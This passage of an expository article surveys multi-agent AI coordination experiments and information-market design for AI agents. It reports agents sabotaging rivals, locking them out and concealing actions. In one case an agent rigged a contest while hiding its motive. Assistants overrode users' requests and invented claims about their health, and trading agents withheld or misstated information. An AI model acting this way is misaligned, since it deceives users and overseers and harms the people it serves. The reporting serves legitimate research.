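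The charter's instructions to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing helped Opus 5 but hardly helped Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had to be told which change to drop, and then it scored about as well without a leader as with one. A specific rule given to every agent could therefore replace a leader, much as a shared tie-breaking rule does for aircraft. But someone still had to write the rule, and four companies sharing a test machine might not agree on who should write it.

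### Information that does not reach the decision

In the clinic, an agent has to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent one, then rebook the patient it displaced. The facts that make a case urgent may come from different callers. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's blood test. Over an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given her father an antibiotic. According to his records, he needs a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he should come in that day, but neither call alone shows this.

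With facts scattered in this way, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded in 56.9% of cases and its coordinator in 92.6%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the rates were 92.8% and 96.8%. Scattered information explains less of the gap for Opus 5, whose team trailed its coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions. When facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run for about 80% of the patients Opus 5's team missed. Opus 5's agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine visit. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

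Messaging did not always help in the clinic. In comparable runs, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it. Agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they were less isolated than agents sharing the token budget without messaging.

The most successful remedy instructed the agents not to substitute an alternative for a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if another caller supplied it, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator in both cases, though the coordinator again never received these instructions. The score also counts only urgent patients and those displaced for them, so a routine caller who took a same-day appointment unnecessarily would barely affect it. The gap between the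 agents and the coordinator before the remedy may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time.

Timing mattered more for the personal assistants. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a budget of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the team not to spend the shared money on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two gluten-free sides are enough. An order that follows his request costs $91.90. Only Darius's assistant can read the note, but whichever assistant opened the order pays.

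Assistants received messages only at the start of their next turn and could add dishes and pay within one turn, so a request could arrive after payment. Across the four models tested, someone had sent the request to the paying assistant in 94–99% of completed orders and bookings, but the assistant had received it before paying in only 47–67%. The final order met the request in 56–68% of cases when it arrived in time and in 19–36% when it did not. Late messages therefore explain part of the problem, but assistants also ignored or failed to carry out requests they had read.

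The assistants also often overrode each other. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against a user's request and left that user worse off, for instance by removing a dish the user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits, which suggests that the assistants kept undoing each other's changes. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, assistants made claims about people's wishes or health that nothing in their information supported. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. Some of the claims came after payment, too late to affect the order. The study does not establish that overrides or unsupported claims caused the low scores.

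House rules against paying early or changing other people's items raised the share of requests honoured from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But assistants still overrode other users' items despite having the rule in their instructions, and more than 90% of these overrides happened before the other user's assistant had sent any message.

Changes to the ordering platform worked better. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs, some of which succeeded the second time without any change. Giving a lead sole control of payment made almost no difference. Blocking payment until the paying assistant had read its messages made a large one:

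| Change before the rerun | Opus 5 runs that now honoured the request | Sonnet 5 runs that now honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can pay | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Payment blocked while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation from each user's assistant | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The lead assistant probably made no difference because it gained authority but no information. It could pay too early just as easily as any other assistant. Forcing assistants to read requests does not ensure that they follow them.

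### Flooded queues and incompatible goals

The users in *Worse Together* wanted different things, but a reasonable compromise always existed. Agents may behave much worse when they cannot see a compromise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate and soon set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs.

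An agent that requests the resource more often gets a larger share as long as the others hold back. Once every agent does this, none of them gains and the system is busy rejecting requests. A leader could stop this, but so could a simple limit on requests. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues for building such limits into the system instead of relying on the agents' restraint. A limit would prevent the excess requests but would not show whose job matters most, which auctions for the same resource are meant to do.

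In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model goals that could not all be met. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Agents running on every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, interfered with each other's access to the system and disguised some of what they were doing.

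Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended: by force, when one agent shut the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; by truce, when every agent agreed; or not at all. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The 98% includes episodes in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so it does not mean that Mythos 5 avoided sabotage. Truces also did not simply become more common with capability. According to a reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, ahead of larger models.

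In many truces the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes they settled the matter themselves by agreeing to build the program in each language, test the speed of each version and keep the fastest. In one case, the agent assigned to Rust proposed this contest because it reasoned that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that the other agents would accept as neutral but that favoured Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their assignments.

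Because the program could end up in only one language, any decision would have disappointed at least two of the three users. The commentary's objection that two users lost what they had asked for would therefore apply to any outcome. A more serious problem is that nobody consulted the users about the choice. They might have cared less about speed than about which language their staff knew, or preferred to leave the program in Python. The contest ended the sabotage and, unlike a coin toss, produced some useful information, but an agent that can propose the test can bias it. Nothing forced the losing agents to keep their word, so a contest among agents less cooperative than copies of Mythos 5 may need an enforceable promise.

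These episodes cannot show how often such conflicts occur in practice, because the researchers assigned the incompatible goals and gave the agents enough control over the system to lock each other out. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but doesn't say how often that behaviour occurred. It tested only Claude models, and all the agents in each episode ran on the same model.

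### What a leader needs, and who would accept one

A coordinator has all the requests and the authority to act on them. The experiments suggest that authority alone achieves little, since restricting payment to one assistant did not help. Advice from an informed lead can be enough if the other agents follow it, as it was with the token budget.

Calling one agent the leader is not enough to improve a group's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. In some groups, the other agents had instructions to take assignments from a "CEO". All the games were bad, and having a CEO made little difference. The commentary attributes this to the CEO's lack of real powers, such as cancelling work or controlling a budget. That may be part of the explanation, but advisory leads on the token budget also had no special control over the jobs and still helped. Their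 task was clearer, with a fixed budget and a usable idea of which jobs mattered. Anthropic observes that current models have poor taste in games, so the CEO may not have known what to ask for.

Replacing a team with a coordinator can also give up benefits, because groups of agents with a common goal can do more than a single agent. However, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that groups may also behave less well. The effect depends heavily on the task. Results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss in the 180 experiments described in The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. Work that splits into independent parts may not need one agent to make all the decisions.

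A coordinator also has to see what every user wants. In the dinner scenario, it could read all four colleagues' notes on food and health, including Darius's diagnosis. Colleagues might accept this, but competing companies would be reluctant to show one agent their budgets and deadlines. Current models have difficulty keeping each user's information separate. *Muses-Bench*, which tests single agents serving several users with conflicting goals and different levels of authority, reports that no model scored above 64.8% at coordinating meetings. Grok 3 Mini scored 99.6% on protecting private information but only 60.1% on usefulness.

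The coordinator's mistakes affect every user it serves. On the token budget, Sonnet 5 did better as coordinator than its teams did, but it still achieved only 32% of the possible value. A malicious user may also be able to plant an instruction that a shared agent then applies to other people's requests. Separate agents limit such damage only if they cannot freely change each other's work, and on the token budget any agent could cancel any job.

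Some users would be worse off with a leader. The instruction to rank by value described giving a user nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome". Rosa might accept getting nothing for a job that can wait until Friday. A rival firm with urgent work would have less reason to accept it, and would gain by claiming that all its jobs were critical. The scenarios avoid this problem because the users describe their priorities honestly. A leader that relies on their descriptions needs a way to check them, or a mechanism that gives users a reason to tell the truth.

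Rival developers would also have to choose the leader, and each might prefer its own model even if all would rather have any leader than none. The choice is therefore another coordination problem, with conflicting interests. The owner of the shared resource is sometimes better placed to solve it. A clinic or delivery service can limit requests, publish a priority order or block payment until an agent has read its messages, and every agent that uses the service must comply, whoever built it. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that a shared workspace may have neither a lead nor guidance, particularly where different users' agents happen to meet.

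## How a market can pool what separate agents know

A leader can use only the information that other agents share with it. In the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, one agent often had the fact that made a case urgent while another handled the booking. An information market, also called a prediction market, pays agents to contribute their information. They trade contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a question, and the price serves as a shared estimate of the answer. Nobody has to decide which agent to believe, because agents tend to make money when they move the price towards the right answer and lose money when they move it away.

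### From contract to settlement

Suppose agents from several developers are working on one software release and want to know whether it will pass its final tests on Friday. A market operator offers Yes shares, which pay $1 if the release passes, and No shares, which pay $1 if it fails. If a Yes share costs $0.50, an agent that puts the chance of passing at 80% expects to gain $0.30 by buying one.

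On an ordinary exchange, this agent would have to find a seller, which is difficult when there are few traders. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that anyone who posts an offer in such a market gives away information with little chance of gaining from it. Even if the agent finds a willing seller, the offer to sell suggests that the seller knows something bad. Economists have proved that perfectly rational traders who want only to profit from their information would not trade with each other.

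An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, avoids this problem. It changes its prices by a published formula after each trade. The operator accepts that the program will probably lose money, which goes to the traders as payment for their information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) considers this design well suited to language models, because they can trade in turn and never have to wait for someone to accept an offer.

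When an agent buys Yes shares, their price rises. The other agents see the rise, consider what the buyer might know, and trade in turn. After the tests, the market maker pays $1 for each winning share and nothing for the rest.

Agents can learn a lot from price changes. Suppose two agents each inspect one component, each component has a 50% chance of being faulty, and a Yes share pays $1 if at least one is faulty. The price opens at $0.75. Agent A finds its component sound and sells until the price is $0.50. Agent B also finds its component sound. Based on its own inspection alone, B would also value the share at $0.50 and would not trade. But if A had found a fault, it would have pushed the price up to $1, so B can tell that both components are sound and sells until the price is close to $0.

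### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The most common formula for such a market maker is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster can expect the highest payment by reporting what it believes. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, explains how one rule can serve many forecasters. Any forecaster may replace the current forecast with its own, and it then receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

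The same rule can run as a market. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold. The market maker keeps track of a cost function:

C(*q*₁, *q*₂) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a positive number that the operator chooses. A trader pays the value of C after its trade minus the value before. The current price of a Yes share is the rate at which C rises as *q*₁ rises:

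*p*₁ = exp(*q*₁/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*))

The Yes and No prices always add up to 1. With a larger *b*, a trader has to buy more shares to move the price by the same amount.

Suppose *b* = 100 and nobody has traded yet. Both quantities are 0, so the price is 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. An agent that believes the release has an 80% chance of passing buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.8. This requires exp(*q*₁/100) = 4, so the agent buys 100 ln 4, or about 138.6, shares. C rises to 100 ln 5, or 160.9, and the agent pays the difference of about 91.6. If the release passes, the agent receives 138.6, for a profit of 47.0. If the release fails, the agent loses the 91.6 it paid. If its belief is right, its expected profit is 0.8 × 138.6 − 91.6, or about 19.3.

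The agent would expect less if it stopped earlier or went further:

| Price at which the agent stops | Shares bought | Cost | Expected profit at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

An agent that trades once and aims only to maximize its average profit therefore does best by moving the price to its true estimate. An agent that has a small budget, or avoids risking a loss of 91.6, will move the price only part of the way.

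The market maker's loss depends only on where the price started and ended. *LOPMM* (2026) gives this loss as *b* times the logarithm of the winning share's final price divided by its opening price. In the example, the market maker loses 100 ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.0, if the release passes, and the agent gains the same amount. The final price cannot exceed 1, so the market maker can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, however many agents trade and however much they know. If a question has N possible answers and all start at the same price, the limit is *b* ln N.

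An agent also gains nothing by splitting a trade among several identities. Suppose an agent uses one account to move the price from 0.5 to 0.65, buying 61.9 shares for 35.7, and a second to move it from 0.65 to 0.8, buying 76.7 shares for 56.0. Together the accounts pay 91.6 for 138.6 shares, the same as a single account would. In a majority vote, however, each extra identity adds a vote. Splitting the trade could still mislead other traders if they mistook the two purchases for independent opinions.

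### When the price reaches the right answer

Markets with human traders have often forecast well. Hanson cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and markets on American presidential elections that were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. These results do not show which questions a market can reliably answer, particularly when each trader knows only a small part of what matters.

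Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, models a market in which a fixed number of traders each have some information, and their combined information determines what a share is worth. The traders start with the same beliefs about how likely each situation is. They can trade repeatedly, and may hold back information or try to mislead each other. Ostrovsky proved that if the share is "separable", its price approaches its true value in every equilibrium.

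A contract is separable if, whenever its payout is uncertain, at least one trader could have seen something that makes its estimate of the payout differ from the price, whatever the price and the traders' starting beliefs. A trader whose estimate differs can profit by trading on the difference, and its trade reveals some of what it knows. The price can therefore settle only at the correct payout.

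Many useful contracts are separable. They include any contract that pays in exactly one combination of circumstances, any whose payout depends on the highest, lowest or median of the traders' observations, and any whose payout can only rise, or only fall, as the sum of those observations rises. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, had already found a similar condition for contracts that depend on yes-or-no facts, each known to one trader. The price always reaches the right answer if the contract adds up the weights it assigns to the true facts and pays when the total reaches a threshold. For any other such contract, some starting beliefs keep the price from reaching the right answer. Their traders simply bid what they thought a share was worth, and the price of a threshold contract reached the right answer in at most as many rounds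 as there were facts.

Traders who think ahead may take longer to pool what they know, because a trader that reveals its information early lets the others profit from it. Ostrovsky's result applies as the number of trades grows without limit, but real markets close after a finite number. He reports that Dimitrov and Sami had earlier studied the logarithmic rule with traders whose information was independent. They found that, in general, trading honestly at once was not an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium was guaranteed to remove all uncertainty after a finite number of trades.

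The theorem also assumes that traders can assign an exact probability to everything. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that the price of a separable contract may fail to reach the right answer if some traders have only vague beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The opening price, which the uninformed market maker sets, can then influence the final price. They define a narrower class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoids the problem. Traders must also work out what each price change reveals, and the AI agents that Galanis tested in 2026 did this well only when it took few steps of reasoning.

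### Two bits that have to match

Suppose two agents have each written half of a program. Each has saved its data in format 0 or format 1, chosen by a coin toss, and knows only its own choice. A Yes share pays $1 if the formats match.

Whichever format A chose, it thinks there is a 50% chance that B chose the same one, and B is in the same position. Both therefore value the share at 0.50, so if the price opens at 0.50, neither can expect to gain by trading. The price stays there and they learn nothing from it, although together they know whether their formats match. Repeatedly announcing their honest estimates would not help, because both would keep announcing 50%. But if one of them named its format, the other would know whether the two match.

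Ostrovsky and Feigenbaum and colleagues both use versions of this puzzle. Adding contracts can solve it. If the operator added a contract on A's format, A would move its price almost to 0 or 1, and B could then price the match correctly. But the operator would have to know that A's format was the missing fact, and would need a way to check what the format was. The operator could avoid guessing which fact was missing by adding a separate contract for every combination of facts, but twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

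The price stays stuck only because the coin is fair. If each agent had chosen format 1 with a probability of 60%, a match would have a 52% chance. An agent with format 1 would put it at 60%, and one with format 0 at 40%, so a single honest trade would reveal the first trader's format. But each agent would still rather let the other trade first. With *b* = 100 and an opening price of 0.52, an agent with format 1 that traded first would expect to earn about 1.3. The other agent would then know the answer and could earn about 51 if the formats matched and about 92 if they did not. Ostrovsky shows that for nearly all starting beliefs the information does come out if the traders follow predictable strategies, but whether it always does when they act partly at random is an open question. Agents that have no reason to lie and know whom to tell can share what they know more easily by sending a message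 than by using a market.

### Settlement, subsidies and manipulation

A market needs an answer that someone can check. It is easy to check whether a release passed its tests, but not whether its design was better than the alternative. The operator can use a measurable substitute, such as the number of faults reported in the first month, but the agents will then forecast that number instead of the quality of the design. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a recent proposal for "self-resolving" markets, for outcomes that nobody can verify. Payments in such a market have to depend on what the traders themselves report. This could be risky among AI agents, since models with similar training could confirm each other's mistakes.

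Someone also has to cover the market maker's losses. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests treating *b* as the price that the operator pays for information. If *b* were 10 instead of 100, every amount in the worked example would be a tenth as large. An agent that had to spend $5 on computing to reach its 80% estimate could then expect to earn only $1.93 from it, instead of $19.27, so it would not make the estimate. Ostrovsky's theorem does not address this problem, because his traders have their information from the start. The post also observes that the operator pays while everyone who sees the price benefits. Companies that would all gain from a shared market might therefore each wait for another to fund it.

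A rich trader may try to push the price to a false level. Suppose the release really has a 50% chance of passing, and an agent buys Yes shares until the price is 0.8. It pays 91.6 for 138.6 shares, so its expected loss is 91.6 − 0.5 × 138.6, or about 22.3. An agent that knows the true chance can push the price back to 0.5 and expect to gain the same amount. The manipulator in effect pays others to correct the price, which is why many economists expected manipulation to be short-lived.

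The argument works only if other agents know that the price is wrong and can afford to correct it. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) model traders, some of whom take the false price as evidence and revise their own estimates towards it, so later trades undo only part of the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi then tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site whose users bet mainly for reputation and for winnings that they can give to charity. They moved the price up or down by five percentage points in randomly chosen markets and left the others alone. Prices moved back quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, as were those whose question also appeared on another platform. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effect may have lasted because the price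 changes were small enough to look plausible, and that a much larger change might fade faster.

One defence is to limit how much each trader may hold. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets with strict limits. Such limits would be hard to enforce among AI agents, because one owner could run many accounts. Under the logarithmic rule, splitting a trade between accounts brings no discount, but it still gets round a cap on each account.

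Agents may also have a stake outside the contract. Suppose the team will publish the release only if the price is above 0.75, and one agent's user would gain $50 from publication. Pushing the price from 0.5 to 0.8 is then worth the expected loss of $22.30. With *b* at 1,000, the expected loss would be $223, enough to deter this agent, but the market maker's maximum loss would rise to $693.

The problem is worse if a trader can affect the outcome. An agent with access to the code could buy No shares at 0.5 and then break the release, for a profit of up to 69.3. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a related problem, in which two players may trade in turn and then vote on the outcome that settles their shares. Their holdings give them a reason to vote for whichever outcome pays them more. The operator could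 ban agents that can affect an outcome from trading on it, but they are often the best informed about it.

### Decision markets

A decision market uses forecasts to choose an action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a conditional market for each option and a rule that turns the final prices into a decision. If a team has to choose between plan X and plan Y, traders in one market forecast whether the release will pass under X, and traders in the other forecast whether it will pass under Y. Once the team has chosen X, nobody can observe what would have happened under Y, so the market maker cannot score the forecasts for Y. The simplest solution is to cancel those trades and return the money.

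If the team picks the plan with the higher price, an agent can profit by lying. Suppose the price is 0.8 for X and 0.3 for Y, with *b* at 100 in both markets. One agent knows that 0.8 is right for X but that Y's true chance is 0.6. If it honestly raises Y's price to 0.6, the team still picks X, the market maker cancels the trades in Y, and the agent earns nothing. If it also pushes X's price down to 0.55, the team picks Y. The market maker then cancels the trades in X, so the agent loses nothing on them, and it expects to earn about 19.2 from its shares in Y. The team then has a 60% chance of success instead of 80%. *Carroll Mechanisms* credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that a well-informed trader can profit in this way in certain kinds of decision market, even if it does not care which option wins.

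The team can repair the incentive by choosing partly at random. Suppose it takes the plan with the higher price 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time, and the market maker divides every gain and loss by the chosen plan's probability. Trades in a plan with a 10% chance then count tenfold when the team chooses it. The agent's honest trade in Y still has an expected profit of about 19.2, although the team will probably choose X. Lying about X now has an expected loss of about 13.8, so the agent does better by not lying. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a general theorem by Chen and colleagues that honest forecasts are strictly the best choice in a decision market if and only if every option has some chance of being picked.

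In this example, the repair lowers the team's average chance of success from 80% to 78%, because the team chooses the worse plan one time in ten. The team could reduce the worse plan's probability to 1%, but trades in that plan would then count 100 times as much. If its market had opened at 0.5, the market maker's maximum loss would rise from 69.3 to about 6,930. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects to both the deliberately poor choices and the rare but very large payments. The agents must also trust the team to carry out the worse plan when the draw selects it. Even a 1% chance of carrying out a plan may be unacceptable if the plan could do serious harm.

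*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a way to avoid the lottery under certain conditions. The agents all report at the same time, without seeing each other's forecasts. None of them can be sure which option will win, and this uncertainty can replace the lottery. However, the agents cannot learn from each other's trades before they report.

These repairs generally assume that the forecasters do not care which option wins, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out. Agents that serve different users usually do care. In *Worse Together*, for instance, each researcher's agent had its own job to run on a shared token budget. An information market could help those agents estimate how long a job would take, but choosing whose job to run would require a mechanism that accounts for what each user wants, such as prices for the tokens.

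## How AI agents perform in information markets

Galanis used 1,772 short markets to test how well AI agents can infer from prices what other traders know. In each market, three agents traded shares in whether a fictional company's next quarterly profit would exceed a target. The answer depended on three signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass one million, and each signal was equally likely to be Yes or No. No agent saw all three signals, but together the agents always had enough information to determine the answer.

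The agents traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each had one, two or three turns. Each started with £1,000, and the market maker used the logarithmic rule with *b* at 100, as in the software-release example. The prompts listed how far various trades would move the price, so bad arithmetic probably doesn't explain the failures.

Eight models from four developers took part: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B. They formed twelve teams. Eight teams each consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four each combined models from three developers. Even within a team, every agent traded for its own profit.

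### Four puzzles of increasing difficulty

The markets used four combinations of payout rule and private information, which Galanis calls structures. The table includes the prices ideal traders would set if each aimed only to profit from its current trade.

| Structure | A Yes share pays if | What each trader sees | Actual signals | Ideal prices after traders 1, 2 and 3 | Median probability on the right answer |
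|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are Yes | One signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | One signal | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | One signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | The other two traders' signals | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the easy structure, trader 1 sees a Yes and sets the price at 0.75, because the share pays if at least one of the other two signals is also a Yes. If it had seen a No, it would have set the price at 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell that trader 1 saw a Yes and, since it also has a Yes, knows that the share will pay. In the medium structure, trader 3 sees a No and doesn't need the other traders' signals. In the hard structure, trader 3 has to infer two signals from two price changes.

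The very hard structure requires a trader to learn from a price that does not move. There are three signals, A, B and C, and trader 1 sees that B and C are both Yes. If A is also Yes, the share pays nothing, and if A is No, it pays £1, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been No, there could not have been two Yes signals, and trader 1 would have pushed the price to 0. Everyone can therefore infer from the 0.50 price that at least one of B and C is Yes.

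Trader 2 sees that A and C are Yes. It does not know B, so it leaves the price at 0.50. If C had been No, trader 2 would have known from trader 1's price that B was Yes. It would then have known all three signals and moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 has seen that A and B are Yes. Because trader 2 left the price unchanged, trader 3 infers that C is also Yes and sells until the price is close to 0.

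This is a version of the dirty-faces puzzle. Three children have dirty faces, and each can see the other two but not her own. A teacher announces that at least one face is dirty, then asks each child in turn whether hers is. The first child doesn't know, so the other two cannot both be clean. The second child doesn't know either. If the third child's face were clean, the second would have realised her own was dirty, so the third can conclude that hers is dirty. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but nothing they wrote while trading suggested they had recognised it.

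Trader 3's conclusion also depends on trader 2 having followed the argument. If trader 2 ignored the first price, it would have left the price at 0.50 whether C was Yes or No. If trader 3 thinks there is only a 50% chance that trader 2 reasoned correctly, its best estimate of the probability that C is Yes is about 0.33, not 0. Independently built agents may know little about each other's reasoning, so they could reasonably settle on estimates far from the right answer.

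All four contracts are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem implies that ideal traders would eventually reach the right price in each. The AI agents did so in the typical easy or medium market, but their final price in the typical very hard market was no better than a coin toss. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

The result for the hard structure may overstate how well the agents reasoned. Every market with a given structure used the same three signals, so the right price was always 1 in the hard structure and 0 in the very hard one. A habit of pushing prices up would therefore look like good reasoning in the first and bad reasoning in the second. The least capable teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both.

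### Talk, time, feedback and capability

Half of the configurations let the agents post public comments, but this did not improve accuracy on average. In theory, comments should make no difference because trading reveals all the agents' information anyway, but in the very hard structure it did not. There, trader 1 could have told trader 3 the signal it was missing in a single honest comment, but trader 1 had little reason to help a rival.

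The agents withheld information in their public comments, which averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes. Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the comments, and it detected more withholding and lying in the three harder structures than in the easy one. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but not reliably on their own last turns. For example, trader 1's last turn in a nine-round market is in round 7, when it can lose nothing by telling the truth. The agents seem to have reacted to the round number instead of planning ahead.

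That may be why asking agents to maximise profit over the whole market, rather than in the current round, made no detectable difference. Longer markets were not detectably more accurate either. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of comments, but it could have missed a modest effect of the profit instructions. The opening price had no clear effect on average, but in the very hard structure, the worst markets ended with larger errors when they had opened closer to the truth.

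In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the agents a summary of the first wave's findings, and accuracy again did not improve. The summary included, for example, which trading position earned the most and that comments had no effect on accuracy. It did not explain how to work out another trader's signal from a price, so this was a weak test of whether agents can learn from experience. The agents did become more secretive, withholding or misstating their signals more often, and the gap between the lengths of their private and public messages grew by about 15 words.

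Teams that scored higher on a general index of AI capability made smaller errors on average, but the median market did not improve. The gain came mainly from avoiding the worst outcomes, in which the agents became almost certain of the wrong answer.

Mixing models neither improved nor worsened results in the typical market. In the worst fifth of markets, teams whose members differed more in capability had somewhat smaller errors. This is weak evidence about independently built agents, because there were only four mixed teams, each model always traded in the same position, and the analysis measured the spread in capability, not the effect of having different developers. There is still reason to expect mixed teams to do reasonably well, because the contract defines what a price means. Agents from different developers can therefore interpret it without the kind of shared convention they needed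 for the light in Cat and Dog.

The average trader lost £46 per market, but would have earned £25 if the final prices had been right. After adjustment for other factors, the third trader gained about £20, while the first lost £58 and the second £100. Gemini 3 Flash was the only one of the eight models to make money on average. Capable agents earned more, and agents with capable rivals earned less. If the agents had independent owners, a company whose agent kept losing would probably withdraw it, and the market would lose that agent's information.

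### Newer models

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each consisted of copies of one model, and a fourth had one agent of each model. The next table compares these four teams with all twelve teams from the first wave in January. "Right" means that the final price was within 0.1 of the correct value, and "confidently wrong" means that it was more than 0.9 away.

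| Structure | Right, January | Right, April | Near 0.5, January | Near 0.5, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

In the very hard structure, the newer models were no more likely to find the answer but much less likely to be confident in the wrong one. The four most capable January teams had already shown much of this change, with 56.2% of their markets ending near 0.5 and 9.0% confidently wrong. Galanis concludes that more capable models are undecided where less capable ones are confidently wrong. This fits the hard structure less well, since almost a fifth of the newer models' markets there still ended close to certainty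 on the wrong answer.

A price near 0.5 is less harmful than a confident mistake, but a user cannot tell from it whether the agents lack the information or have failed to combine it. If the three agents had been willing to share their signals, a coordinator could have counted the Yes answers instead. The market in this experiment worked reliably only when the inferences were short, though models released since April may be able to follow longer ones.

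### A market with one model in both roles

Some researchers use a market format to make a single model more accurate. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one copy of a model, the market maker, answers a question, gives its reasons and states a probability. A second copy, the trader, writes an argument intended to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then answers again after reading the trader's arguments. The exchange ends after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other.

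Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five sets of questions, using models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, Scruples contains ethical dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. The other two sets, both from the ETHICS collection, cover basic moral intuitions and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

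| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, moral intuitions | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

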